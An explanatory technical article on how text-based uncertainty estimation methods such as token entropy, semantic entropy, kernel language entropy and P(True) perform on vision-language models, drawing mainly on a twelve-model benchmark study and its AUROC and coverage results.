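# How Well Text Uncertainty Methods Work on Vision-Language Models

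## What the methods measure and what counts as transfer

Uncertainty estimation gives each of a language model's answers a number that is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A system can use this number to decide when to withhold an answer or pass the question to a person or a stronger model. Researchers developed most of the methods on text. They asked a model trivia, reading-comprehension or arithmetic questions, compared its answers with reference answers, and looked for quantities that separated the wrong answers from the right ones.

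A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and some text as input and writes a text answer. Several groups have applied text uncertainty methods to VLMs, often with almost no change. Whether the methods still work depends partly on what "work" means, so this section first describes how a VLM produces an answer and what each method uses from that process.

### From image to answer

A typical VLM joins two trained networks, a vision encoder and a language model. The vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and computes vectors for them, and a small connecting layer converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the image vectors and the question as one sequence, then generates an answer as any text model does. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the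 sequence and repeats until it picks the token that ends the answer.

When a text model answers a clear question wrongly, the cause lies in what it learned or how it used what it learned. A VLM can also go wrong earlier, because its language model receives only the image encoder's vectors, not the picture itself. For example, if a photographed electricity meter shows 4817 but the vectors for the second digit resemble those of a 3, the language model may write 4317 and assign it high probability, even though nothing went wrong after the encoder. This is a perceptual error, a wrong answer caused by misseeing the image. In a knowledge error, the model recognises what the image shows but gets the fact wrong. A VLM can also rely on its language prior, the answer it would favour from the question alone. Asked for the colour of a banana, it may write "yellow" even when the banana in the image is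 green.

The four families of methods described below all estimate uncertainty from the language model, using its probabilities, its repeated answers, its judgment of its own answer, or its internal vectors. None of them independently checks the answer against the image, so a perceptual error can raise the uncertainty score only if it affects one of these signals.

### Token-level scores

Write $x$ for the input (in a VLM, image and question together) and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ for an answer of $L$ tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

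$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x).$$

The simplest uncertainty score is $1 - P(y \mid x)$. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has sequence probability 0.68, so its score is 0.32. Longer answers multiply more factors, so they look more uncertain even when each token is likely. Ten tokens at 0.95 each have a sequence probability of only 0.60. Some methods correct for this by averaging the log-probability over the tokens.

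Sequence probability uses only the tokens that the model wrote. Token entropy also takes account of the tokens it could have written instead:

$$H_l = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{<l}, x)\, \ln P(v \mid y_{<l}, x),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If two tokens share the probability equally, the entropy is 0.69; if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06. To get one number for the answer, one takes the mean or the maximum of $H_l$ over its positions. The choice matters for the meter. If the model writes one token per digit, is sure of three digits and torn between 8 and 3 on the fourth, the mean entropy is about 0.17 and the maximum 0.69. The mean dilutes a local doubt that the maximum keeps.

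These scores need access to the token probabilities, which open-weight models provide and many commercial services do not. They require no extra generation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. But developers usually run question answering at a low temperature, which sharpens the probabilities before the model picks a token and leaves little entropy to measure. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, a comparison on twelve VLMs, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) therefore had each model write its answer at temperature 0.1, then generate again at temperature 1 only to measure entropy. This doubles the computation, but rescaling the stored probabilities would not give the same result, because a different token at any step changes every distribution after it.

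### Sampling-based scores

Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about both the answer and its wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with a question about the capital of France. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1 has an entropy of 0.94. A model that gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1 has the same entropy when each string is counted separately, even though it gives Paris a total probability of 0.9. Merging the two phrasings lowers the entropy to 0.33.

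Semantic entropy is the entropy after that merging. One samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and computes

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$. Two answers go into one group if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a second language model decides on entailment. In Kuhn and colleagues this was a small classifier; when they labelled 300 generations by hand, its decisions were right in 92.7% of cases on one dataset and 95.5% on another. In the later journal version, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a general-purpose model took over the job. Grouping can still fail. One of their own examples asks when a broadcaster launched its digital service; the classifier separated answers that gave the full date from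 answers that gave only the year, and the score came out high although the model had it right.

The probability of a group can come from the token probabilities or from the share of samples that fall into the group. Farquhar and colleagues call the second method the discrete version. It needs only the generated text and did about as well in their experiments.

Back to the meter. Ask ten times what it reads, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. Seven answers amount to 4817, two to 4317 and one to 4811. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and

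$$SE = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers in ten different groups would give 2.30, the most that ten samples allow. Now take a photograph in which glare has closed the gap between an 8 and a 3, and let the model write 4317 all ten times. There is one group with share 1, and the score is $-1 \ln 1 = 0$. That is the lowest value possible, and the answer is wrong.

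Semantic entropy resamples the words of the answer, but the encoder processes the picture the same way each time, so all ten answers start from the same vectors. If those vectors lead the language model to assign similar probabilities to two digits, the samples split and the score rises. If they lead it to strongly favour the wrong digit, a hundred samples would give that digit too. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for text, to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed, and they state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. Its usefulness for a VLM therefore depends on how many of the model's misreadings vary from sample to sample.

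Semantic entropy has more than one formula. The 2023 paper estimates the entropy by averaging $-\ln p_c$ over the groups with equal weight, while the 2024 paper weights each group by its probability, as above. For the same shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the older formula gives 1.42 and the newer one gives 0.80, so a threshold fitted to one does not fit the other. Some variants do not use hard groups. Kernel language entropy, which Seifi and colleagues include, builds a graph of which samples entail which and takes the entropy of that graph, so it can account for partial agreement between answers.

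The usual complaint about semantic entropy is that it takes a lot of compute. With ten samples, the model generates eleven answers per question, including the one the user receives. The method also checks entailment between up to 45 pairs of samples, though Kuhn and colleagues argue that these checks take little compute compared with sampling, because the classifier is small and each new answer only has to be compared with one member of each group.

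### Self-assessment

P(True) is computed by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and reading the probabilities of the two options. If the model assigns 0.6 to "True" and 0.2 to "False" (the rest going to other tokens), the normalised probability of "True" is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the uncertainty score is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which tested it on a model with 52 billion parameters and found that self-evaluation improves when the prompt also shows many sampled answers. Later studies implement it differently. Farquhar and colleagues list the sampled answers in the prompt and add up to 20 solved examples with the correct verdicts, so their version uses some supervision and about a dozen calls per question. Seifi and colleagues show only the answer being judged, without the other samples, which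 takes two calls. When two studies disagree about P(True), their implementations are one of the first things to check.

Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is the model's own written report of how sure it is, so measuring it doesn't require token probabilities. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) implements several versions. The model can give a number in the same reply as the answer, give a number in a second turn, make several guesses with a number for each, reason before giving a number, or use a phrase such as "likely" that a table converts into a number. The method takes one or two calls and works with any service that returns text. Seifi and colleagues add a cruder version, in which the prompt allows the model to write "UNKNOWN" instead of an answer.

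In a VLM, both methods use the same image vectors that produced the answer. If those vectors wrongly encode a number as something close to 4317, the model will check the answer 4317 against the same wrong encoding. Self-assessment may still catch other kinds of errors, as well as misreadings that left the language model in doubt.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the vectors that the network computes internally at each layer and token. The usual choice is logistic regression:

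$$p(\text{wrong} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at one chosen layer and token, $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. An accuracy probe learns from answers marked right or wrong. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train on a different target: whether the semantic entropy of the question is high or low, with the cut placed so that the two halves are as uniform as possible. This requires ten samples for each training question but no reference answers. They read the hidden state either at the last token of the answer or at the last token of the question, and in the latter case the score is ready before the model has written a word.

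A trained probe adds almost no computation per question, but it needs access to the model's hidden states and training questions similar to those it will be used on. The table compares the families of methods, and its count of calls includes the one that generates the answer.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Calls per question | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, token entropy | Token probabilities | 1, or 2 with a separate pass at higher temperature | None |
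| Semantic entropy, ten samples | Generated text; token probabilities in the standard version | 11, plus entailment checks by another model | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 2, or about 12 if the prompt lists sampled answers | None, or up to 20 in the prompt |
| Stated confidence | Generated text | 1 or 2 | None |
| Probe | Hidden states | 1 | Many for an accuracy probe; none for a semantic entropy probe, which needs sampled answers instead |

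### How studies score the scores

Every measure in this subsection requires answers already marked right or wrong, and how reliable those marks are is a separate question.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. (The 2023 semantic entropy paper states this definition backwards; the 2024 paper states it correctly.) Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three right ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. If a model misreads an image, such as a meter, the same way in every sample, its wrong answer has a semantic entropy of 0. That answer can at best tie with a right one, and it scores below every right answer whose samples disagreed, so semantic entropy does worse than chance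 on consistently misread images.

AUC-PR is computed from the answers that a threshold flags as doubtful. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged, and AUC-PR averages precision over all levels of recall. Its chance level is the base rate, the share of wrong answers in the test set. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, flagging at random gives an expected precision of 0.2 at any threshold. AUC-PR values from test sets with different error rates are therefore not comparable. For example, Vashurin and colleagues check single claims in generated biographies. Sequence probability reaches an AUC-PR of 0.33 on English claims, 20.5% of which are false, and 0.74 on Russian claims from another model, 58.6% of which are false. Yet its AUROC is higher on the English claims (0.65) than on the Russian ones (0.59).

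Calibration error (ECE) asks whether a confidence of 80% means being right 80% of the time. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ answers fall into bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are right and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ their mean confidence. Let 60 answers carry a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers a confidence of 0.5, of which 20 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, and ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A low value can be empty. Those 100 answers include 65 right ones, and a method that assigned 0.65 to all of them would have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Seifi and colleagues print the ECE of such a constant prediction beside their results for this reason. Semantic entropy and token entropy are also not probabilities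 to begin with, and need a conversion fitted on marked answers before ECE means anything.

Coverage at risk is the measure closest to practical use. It is the largest share of questions that a system can answer while keeping the error rate on them at or below a set limit. Suppose a model gives 20 answers, 12 of them right, and the limit is 20%. If the ten answers with the lowest uncertainty include two wrong ones, and accepting any larger number would give an error rate above 20%, coverage is 0.5. With a perfect ranking, the 12 right answers would come first and the system could accept three wrong ones after them, for a coverage of 15/20, or 0.75. In general, the maximum coverage is $a/(1-r)$ for accuracy $a$ and risk limit $r$, as long as $a$ is below $1-r$. Accurate models get high coverage even from a mediocre uncertainty score, so the measure is poor for comparing scores across models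 unless the maximum is reported too.

The LM-Polygraph benchmark reports a fifth measure, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It measures how the average quality of the remaining answers rises as one discards the most uncertain ones, rescaled so that a random order scores 0, a perfect order scores 1, and anything worse than random is negative. PRR does not convert into AUROC, so only the ranking of methods can be compared across the two measures.

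### What the methods achieve on text

Kuhn and colleagues first tested semantic entropy on a language model with 30 billion parameters. They report an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model can read a passage containing the answer. Simply counting the groups of samples with the same meaning gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the ten samples fell into 3.9 groups on average when the answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

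Farquhar and colleagues widened the test to five question sets and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over all 30 combinations, semantic entropy scored 0.790, P(True) 0.698, the entropy over word strings 0.691, and a probe on the final hidden state 0.687. P(True) seemed to improve with model size. The probe's score fell further when it was trained on questions from a different dataset. Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes generalize better to new tasks than accuracy probes do, but don't match the methods that sample ten times.

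Both semantic entropy papers come from the group that invented the method. The LM-Polygraph benchmark is a useful check, and it is less flattering. Vashurin and colleagues ran some thirty methods under one protocol; on question answering with two models of 7 and 12 billion parameters, plain sequence probability had a mean PRR of 0.48 and 0.43, and semantic entropy 0.43 and 0.35. The gap was widest on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where there is hardly any wording to vary. Their breakdown by the length of the answer, over question answering, translation and summarisation together, shows the order turning over:

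| PRR by answer length in characters | 1–2 | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |

The task may explain some of this, since the shortest answers are mostly multiple-choice letters and the long ones come from other datasets. Still, no one can say which method is best on text without specifying how long the answers are.

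P(True) does badly throughout the table. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that their models were too small for it, and their version also lacks the solved examples. Their suspicion fits the trend that Farquhar and colleagues saw, and the original paper used a 52-billion-parameter model. How well stated confidence works also depends on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, the better versions reached a PRR of 0.44 on MMLU, compared with 0.32 for the best sampling-based method, but on CoQA they stayed at 0.28 or below, compared with 0.36. With the chat version of the 12-billion-parameter model, no version of stated confidence averaged above 0.25, while the best sampling-based method averaged 0.38.

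### Three meanings of transfer

Saying that a text method "transfers" to VLMs can mean that its score beats chance on visual questions. Any study with images and graded answers can test this by checking for an AUROC above 0.5 or an AUC-PR above the base rate. This is a weak test, and passing it reveals little about perceptual errors, because AUROC averages over all the wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's errors are knowledge errors, which a score ranks with an AUROC of 0.9, and the other half are misreadings of the image, on which the same score does no better than chance. The overall AUROC is 0.70, about what several respectable methods achieve on text, even though the score can't detect the misreadings. To find this out, a study has to separate the errors by cause or alter the image.

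Someone choosing a method will care more about a second meaning of transfer, that the methods rank in the same order on images as on text. A study that tests only images cannot establish whether the order has changed. Its ranking can be compared with a published ranking from text, but then the models, answer lengths and rules for marking answers differ too, and the text results above show how much those matter. Token-level scores beat semantic entropy on short text answers and lose to it on long ones. If token-level scores win on short answers in a VLM study, the result matches the pattern from text, but a reader who knew only the averages in Farquhar and colleagues would mistake it for a reversal. P(True) ranks second in that paper and is close to useless in LM-Polygraph, so almost any result for it on images would agree with one of the two.

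A proper text control would keep the language model, the marking rule and the length of the answers fixed, and vary only whether the image's content is given as a picture or in words. This is hard to do because a description can give away the answer. If the question asks for the reading on a meter, for example, a description that includes the reading already contains the answer. Seifi and colleagues leave a matched comparison with text-only models to future work.

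The third meaning of transfer is that a number set on one kind of task still applies on another. The number might be an entropy of 0.4, above which answers deserve a warning, or a score that corresponds to a 30% chance of error. Good ranking on both tasks does not guarantee this. Suppose right answers score around 0.2 and wrong ones around 0.6 on the first task, but around 1.0 and 2.0 on the second. The ranking may be equally good on both, yet a threshold of 0.4 flags nearly every answer on the second. Conformal prediction picks the threshold so that errors provably stay under a limit, but this guarantee too holds only for new questions that resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

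A study without text-only tasks can test this between one visual task and another, but not from text to images. Seifi and colleagues partly test it by pooling up to 60 answers from each of their benchmarks, choosing for every model and method the single threshold that classifies the most pooled answers correctly, and applying it unchanged to each benchmark. This tests whether one threshold works across a mixture of tasks, but not whether it works on a new task, because every benchmark contributed to the pool. The smallest benchmark has only 60 items, so all of them could have been used to choose the threshold.

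## Token, sampling and self-judgement scores on twelve models

Seifi and colleagues ran every family of methods except trained probes on two series of open-weight VLMs, InternVL and Qwen-VL. The twelve models cover two generations of each series and three sizes of each generation. The smallest model in each generation has 2 billion parameters, and the largest has between 26 and 72 billion. Each model answered the same questions under three random seeds. GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, compared every answer with a reference and marked it right or wrong.

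The questions come from five benchmarks, which the study groups by answer length. The short-answer sets are ScienceQA and MMMU, where the model writes only the number of a multiple-choice option, and MM-Vet, which asks for a word or a short phrase. The sentence-length set is FSVQA200, which asks for one full sentence. The long-answer sets are LLaVA-Bench, which asks for several sentences, and MM-Vet Long, which repeats the MM-Vet questions with an instruction to answer in detail. In the table below, each cell gives AUROC and then coverage at a 20% error limit. "Passes" is the number of times the VLM runs per question, including the run that writes the answer.

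| Score | Passes | Short | Sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy, T = 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.19 | 0.56 / 0.08 |
| Maximum token entropy, T = 1 | 2 | 0.75 / 0.49 | 0.64 / 0.47 | 0.57 / 0.09 |
| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 / 0.45 | 0.72 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 / 0.47 | 0.64 / 0.44 | 0.72 / 0.30 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.33 |

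Kernel language entropy (KLE) has the best AUROC on short and long answers, and P(True) has the best on sentences. The study still recommends token entropy for short answers, because its AUROC is within 0.01 of KLE's and it takes two passes instead of eleven. The actual difference in compute is larger, because grouping KLE's ten samples takes up to 90 further calls to a text model with 7 billion parameters. For a 2-billion-parameter VLM, the grouping may well take more compute than generating the answers.

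The averages by length hide a good deal, because each set counts equally whatever its size. AUROC for the separate sets looks like this:

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Token entropy, T = 1 | P(True) | KLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 2,017 | 84.9% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| MMMU | 825 | 45.8% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| MM-Vet | 218 | 55.4% | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| FSVQA200 | 200 | 68.7% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
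| MM-Vet Long | 218 | 54.6% | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 60 | 56.6% | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

KLE owes its lead on short answers entirely to the 218 questions of MM-Vet. On the 2,842 multiple-choice questions, token entropy is slightly ahead.

### Why ten samples add little on multiple choice

A multiple-choice answer is a single digit, and a model often gives the same digit in all ten samples, even at temperature 1. The ten samples fell into an average of 1.42 groups on ScienceQA and 2.28 on MMMU. If a model gives option 2 a probability of 0.85 and option 3 a probability of 0.15, the token entropy computed from these probabilities is 0.42. Semantic entropy estimates the split from ten samples. In about one case in five (0.85¹⁰ = 0.20), all ten samples are option 2 and the score is 0, the same as if the model had given option 2 a probability of 1.

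Semantic entropy ties with token entropy on ScienceQA at 0.79 and scores lower on MMMU, at 0.68 against 0.72. The main drawback of sampling here is that it takes eleven passes to estimate a distribution that the model computes anyway.

### The second pass at temperature 1

Token entropy is only competitive when the model generates a second time at a higher temperature. At the temperature of the delivered answer, 0.1, its AUROC on short answers is 0.62, and the second pass raises it to 0.75. The reason lies in what temperature does to the probabilities. If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it has

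$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 0.1$ the exponent is 10. A model that gives two digits probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 now gives them 0.983 and 0.017, and the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.09.

Top-p filtering removes even this remainder. Like most deployed systems, the models in this study sample only from the most probable tokens, adding tokens until their probabilities reach 0.9. Seifi and colleagues compute entropy after this filter. In the example, the leading digit passes 0.9 alone, so the filter drops the other digit and the entropy is exactly 0. With two candidates at $T = 0.1$, this happens whenever the leader has more than about 55% at $T = 1$. Splits of 56 to 44 and 99 to 1 therefore get the same score, and no threshold can separate the answers. On MMMU, where more than half of the answers are wrong, coverage averages 0.00 at $T = 0.1$. At $T = 1$, the filter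 reduces a token's entropy to 0 only when the leader already has 90%, so most of the differences remain and coverage on MMMU rises to 0.15.

*Generating with Confidence* (2023), a study of text models, similarly reports that its sampling-based methods should not work at all at very low temperature.

When *Generating with Confidence* lowers the temperature from its default to 0.5, the samples vary less and uncertainty becomes harder to estimate. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), the AUROC of semantic entropy rises from 0.55 at temperature 0.3 to 0.70 at 1.0 and 0.77 at 1.4, while P(True), which doesn't depend on varied samples, stays between 0.52 and 0.57. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that, on easy and medium questions, correct chains of reasoning have higher entropy than incorrect ones at low temperature but lower entropy at high temperature.

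The best temperature is less clear. Kuhn and colleagues got their best result on trivia questions at 0.5, because samples at higher temperatures were more varied but less accurate. The VLM study avoids part of this trade-off by using its higher-temperature pass only to estimate uncertainty, but it compares only two temperatures.

Whether the second pass is necessary depends on the length of the answer. The argument against rescaling the stored probabilities is sound for answers of many tokens. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) shows this on text. It measures entropy at a higher temperature while forcing the model to follow its low-temperature output, and the result differs widely from the entropy of text the model samples at the higher temperature.

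For a multiple-choice answer, though, the decisive token is usually the first one, and its raw distribution is the same in both passes because it depends only on the image and the question. A system that keeps the raw probabilities, before sharpening and filtering, could compute the $T = 1$ entropy of that token from the first pass. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) relies on this separation between the distribution a model samples from and the log-probabilities that inference software returns. Seifi and colleagues do not include such a variant, although they read P(True) from raw probabilities because the filters would push it to 0.5 or 1. Some of the gain from 0.62 to 0.75 may therefore be available in one pass.

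### Graded similarity instead of groups

Semantic entropy puts two answers either in the same group or in different ones. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, object that this discards degrees of similarity: "apple" ends up as far from "granny smith" as from "house". Their alternative starts from a graph with one node for each sampled answer. In the VLM study, the weight $W_{ij}$ between two answers is 2 if each entails the other, 1 if the entailment holds in one direction only, and 0 otherwise. With $D$ the diagonal matrix of each node's total weight, one computes

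$$L = D - W, \qquad K = e^{-tL}, \qquad \mathrm{KLE} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$ after rescaling so that they sum to 1. The matrix $K$, called a heat kernel, spreads similarity along the edges of the graph, and $t$ (0.3 in this study) sets how far. Ten answers that all entail one another give 0.15, and ten unrelated answers give 2.30.

Two models might each describe the same picture of an animal ten times. The first writes "a dog", "a cat", "a fox", "a rabbit" and "a hen", twice each. The second writes "a dog", "a brown dog", "a small brown dog", "a small brown dog asleep" and "a small brown dog asleep on a sofa", also twice each. Both sets form five groups with a share of 0.2 each, so semantic entropy computed from the shares is 1.61 for both. In the second set, every longer description entails the shorter ones, so each pair of groups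 has a weight of 1. KLE is 2.15 for the first set and 1.10 for the second.

This matters for free-form answers because their samples fall into five or six groups on most questions, and the entropy of the groups then varies little between right and wrong answers. On multiple choice, two options never entail each other, so the graph adds nothing and the two scores perform alike. On MM-Vet, however, KLE reaches an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

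Some of that difference may be an artefact. In one example from the study's appendix, InternVL2-2B answers "USA" to a question about which country has the highest profit margin, and the reference answer is Australia. The semantic entropy is 2.30, which requires ten separate groups. KLE is 0.15, which requires ten answers that all entail one another, and the maximum token entropy is 0. Semantic entropy and KLE conflict here even though they use the same ten samples and entailment judgements. A second example, from Qwen2-VL-2B, has the same three values. The most likely explanation is that the grouping step sometimes split identical short answers. If it did so often, 0.71 is too low for semantic entropy, and part of KLE's lead on MM-Vet comes from avoiding that error.

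Other results fit that suspicion. The MM-Vet samples formed 5.62 groups on average, more than the 5.48 on MM-Vet Long, even though short answers have less room to differ. When Seifi and colleagues removed the options from ScienceQA and MMMU and had the models write their own answers, KLE scored 0.81 and semantic entropy 0.80. On sentences and long answers, KLE leads by 0.02 to 0.04, which is probably closer to the benefit of graded similarity.

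In *Not All Inconsistency is Equal* (AAAI 2026), Shi, Yue and colleagues make a related criticism of discrete semantic entropy. They argue that the number of groups dominates the score, so harmless variation can look worse than contradiction. In their illustration, answers that differ only in wording or detail form three groups, split 40–40–20, and score 1.522 bits. Answers that contradict one another form two groups, split 60–40, and score only 0.971 bits. In a further test, all the methods they compared gave a higher score to the pair "cut apple" and "process fruit" than to "cut apple" and "wash banana".

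Shi and colleagues' remedy measures separately how far apart the groups lie and how strongly they contradict each other, then averages the two. Across thirteen VLMs on MM-Vet-V2, a successor to MM-Vet, counting the groups gives a mean AUROC of 0.65, discrete semantic entropy 0.68 and the new score 0.69. On medical images the figures are 0.62, 0.64 and 0.65. Their complaint is largely right, since the count alone accounts for most of semantic entropy's performance, but correcting for it gains only about 0.01. They did not test KLE, which handles their fruit example properly because "cut apple" entails "process fruit" but not "wash banana". One of the other graph-based scores they did test averaged 0.59 on MM-Vet-V2, well below discrete semantic entropy. They sampled answers at temperature 0.1 from blurred images and reworded questions, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with those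 of the twelve-model study.

### Sentences and the single fact

P(True) leads on FSVQA200, with an AUROC of 0.72 and a coverage of 0.65. Seifi and colleagues hypothesize that this is because a question such as "What color is the tile floor?" asks about one fact, so a single true-or-false verdict is enough to express doubt about the answer. They suggest that a single verdict can't show which of the many claims in a long answer is doubtful, and that multiple choice pushes the model to commit to one of the options.

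Abstention rates fit this hypothesis. When the prompt allowed the answer "unknown", the models gave it on 13.3% of FSVQA200 questions and 16.8% of MM-Vet questions, but on only 3.3% of MM-Vet Long questions and about 5 to 6% of multiple-choice questions. P(True) fits less well. Its AUROC is 0.72 on both sentences and long answers, although the hypothesis predicts a drop on long answers, and it is 0.77 on ScienceQA. P(True) scores highest on sentences mostly because the other methods do worse there than on short answers. Token entropy falls from 0.75 to 0.64 and KLE from 0.76 to 0.68.

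P(True)'s lead also depends heavily on its results for the Qwen2-VL models. It scores 0.83 on Qwen2-VL-2B and 0.86 on Qwen2-VL-72B, but 0.63 on Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.61 on Qwen3-VL-32B.

### Long answers

MM-Vet and MM-Vet Long contain the same images and questions, and the models are about equally accurate on both, at 55.4% and 54.6%. The main difference is answer length. Token entropy at $T = 1$ falls from 0.74 on MM-Vet to 0.57 on MM-Vet Long, and its coverage falls from 0.38 to 0.06.

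A long answer contains many tokens whose uncertainty has nothing to do with the facts. Suppose the model gives equal probability to two values for one digit of a meter reading, so the entropy at that token is 0.69. In a 100-token answer, this adds only 0.007 to the mean. The maximum can miss the digit too, because the same answer may open with "The image", followed by "shows", "depicts", "features" or "contains" with equal probability. The entropy at the verb is then 1.39, higher than at the digit. The second pass, at $T = 1$, also produces a different long text with its own claims and phrasing, so the entropy belongs to that text rather than to the answer the user received.

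Sampling methods compare whole answers, so they count a different meter reading as disagreement but not a different choice of verb. KLE falls from 0.81 with single-word answers to 0.75 with longer ones, while semantic entropy barely changes, from 0.71 to 0.72. P(True) rises from 0.63 to 0.73, which Seifi and colleagues attribute to a single word giving the model little to evaluate. Answer length affects more than which method to choose, and a later section discusses it as a confound in other comparisons.

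Sampling still fails on long answers when the model repeats the same mistake across samples. In the study's examples, a model introduces the film *12 Angry Men* as *To Kill a Mockingbird*, or names the wrong historical figure or plant disease. The samples largely agreed, and the semantic entropy of these errors stayed below the median for their benchmark.

### Self-judgement improves with size

Averaged over all six sets, P(True) has an AUROC of 0.66 for the 2-billion-parameter models, 0.71 at 7 to 8 billion and 0.75 at 26 to 72 billion. KLE stays between 0.73 and 0.75 and token entropy at 0.67 to 0.68. P(True) thus catches up with KLE at the largest size for two passes instead of eleven. On long answers it goes past it:

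| Long answers | 2B | 7–8B | 26–72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), AUROC / coverage | 0.69 / 0.20 | 0.71 / 0.34 | 0.76 / 0.53 |
| KLE, AUROC / coverage | 0.75 / 0.19 | 0.74 / 0.33 | 0.72 / 0.48 |

The trend is uneven. In the InternVL3.5 generation, P(True) scores 0.71 at both 2 and 8 billion parameters and 0.74 at the largest size. On FSVQA200, where it leads, its score barely changes with size, averaging 0.71 for the four smallest models and 0.72 for the four largest. With only four models at each size, one generation can noticeably move an average.

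Still, these results are better than those on text in the LM-Polygraph benchmark, where P(True) was worse than random on models of 7 and 12 billion parameters. The VLMs are newer, and the prompts and tasks differ, so the difference doesn't show that images make self-judgement easier. P(True) can also catch errors that the other scores miss. When asked which city a map marks, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the wrong one, with a token entropy of 0 and ten identical samples. It then gave its answer a probability of only 0.01 of being true.

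### How many questions a system could answer

For accuracy $a$ and error limit $r$, coverage can be at most $a/(1-r)$. A perfect score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so the system can accept all the right answers and then add wrong ones until they make up a share $r$ of the total. The right answers are then a share $1-r$ of what it accepts. On long answers the twelve models average 55.6% accuracy. With an error limit of 20%, a system with a perfect score would accept 556 right answers and 139 wrong ones out of 1,000, so the ceiling on coverage is about 0.70.

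| | Accuracy | Ceiling at 20% errors | Best single method | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 62.0% | 0.78 | 0.51 (KLE) | 66% |
| Sentence | 68.7% | 0.86 | 0.65 (P(True)) | 76% |
| Long | 55.6% | 0.70 | 0.36 (P(True)) | 52% |

The figure for short answers averages very unequal datasets. On ScienceQA most models are more than 80% accurate, so they can answer everything without any uncertainty score, and nearly every method has a coverage of 0.90 or more. On MMMU the best method reaches 0.20, about a third of the 0.57 ceiling. Seifi and colleagues attribute the gap to confident wrong answers that none of the scores rank as doubtful. These figures slightly overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the calculation picks the best threshold after seeing which answers are right, while a deployed system has to choose its threshold beforehand.

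Coverage varies more with the choice of model than with the choice of method, because its ceiling depends on accuracy. Averaged over the best method of each family, coverage ranges from 0.20 to 0.61 across the twelve models. Averaged over models, it ranges from 0.17 to 0.46 across methods. AUROC instead varies more across methods (0.59 to 0.74) than across models (0.67 to 0.75).

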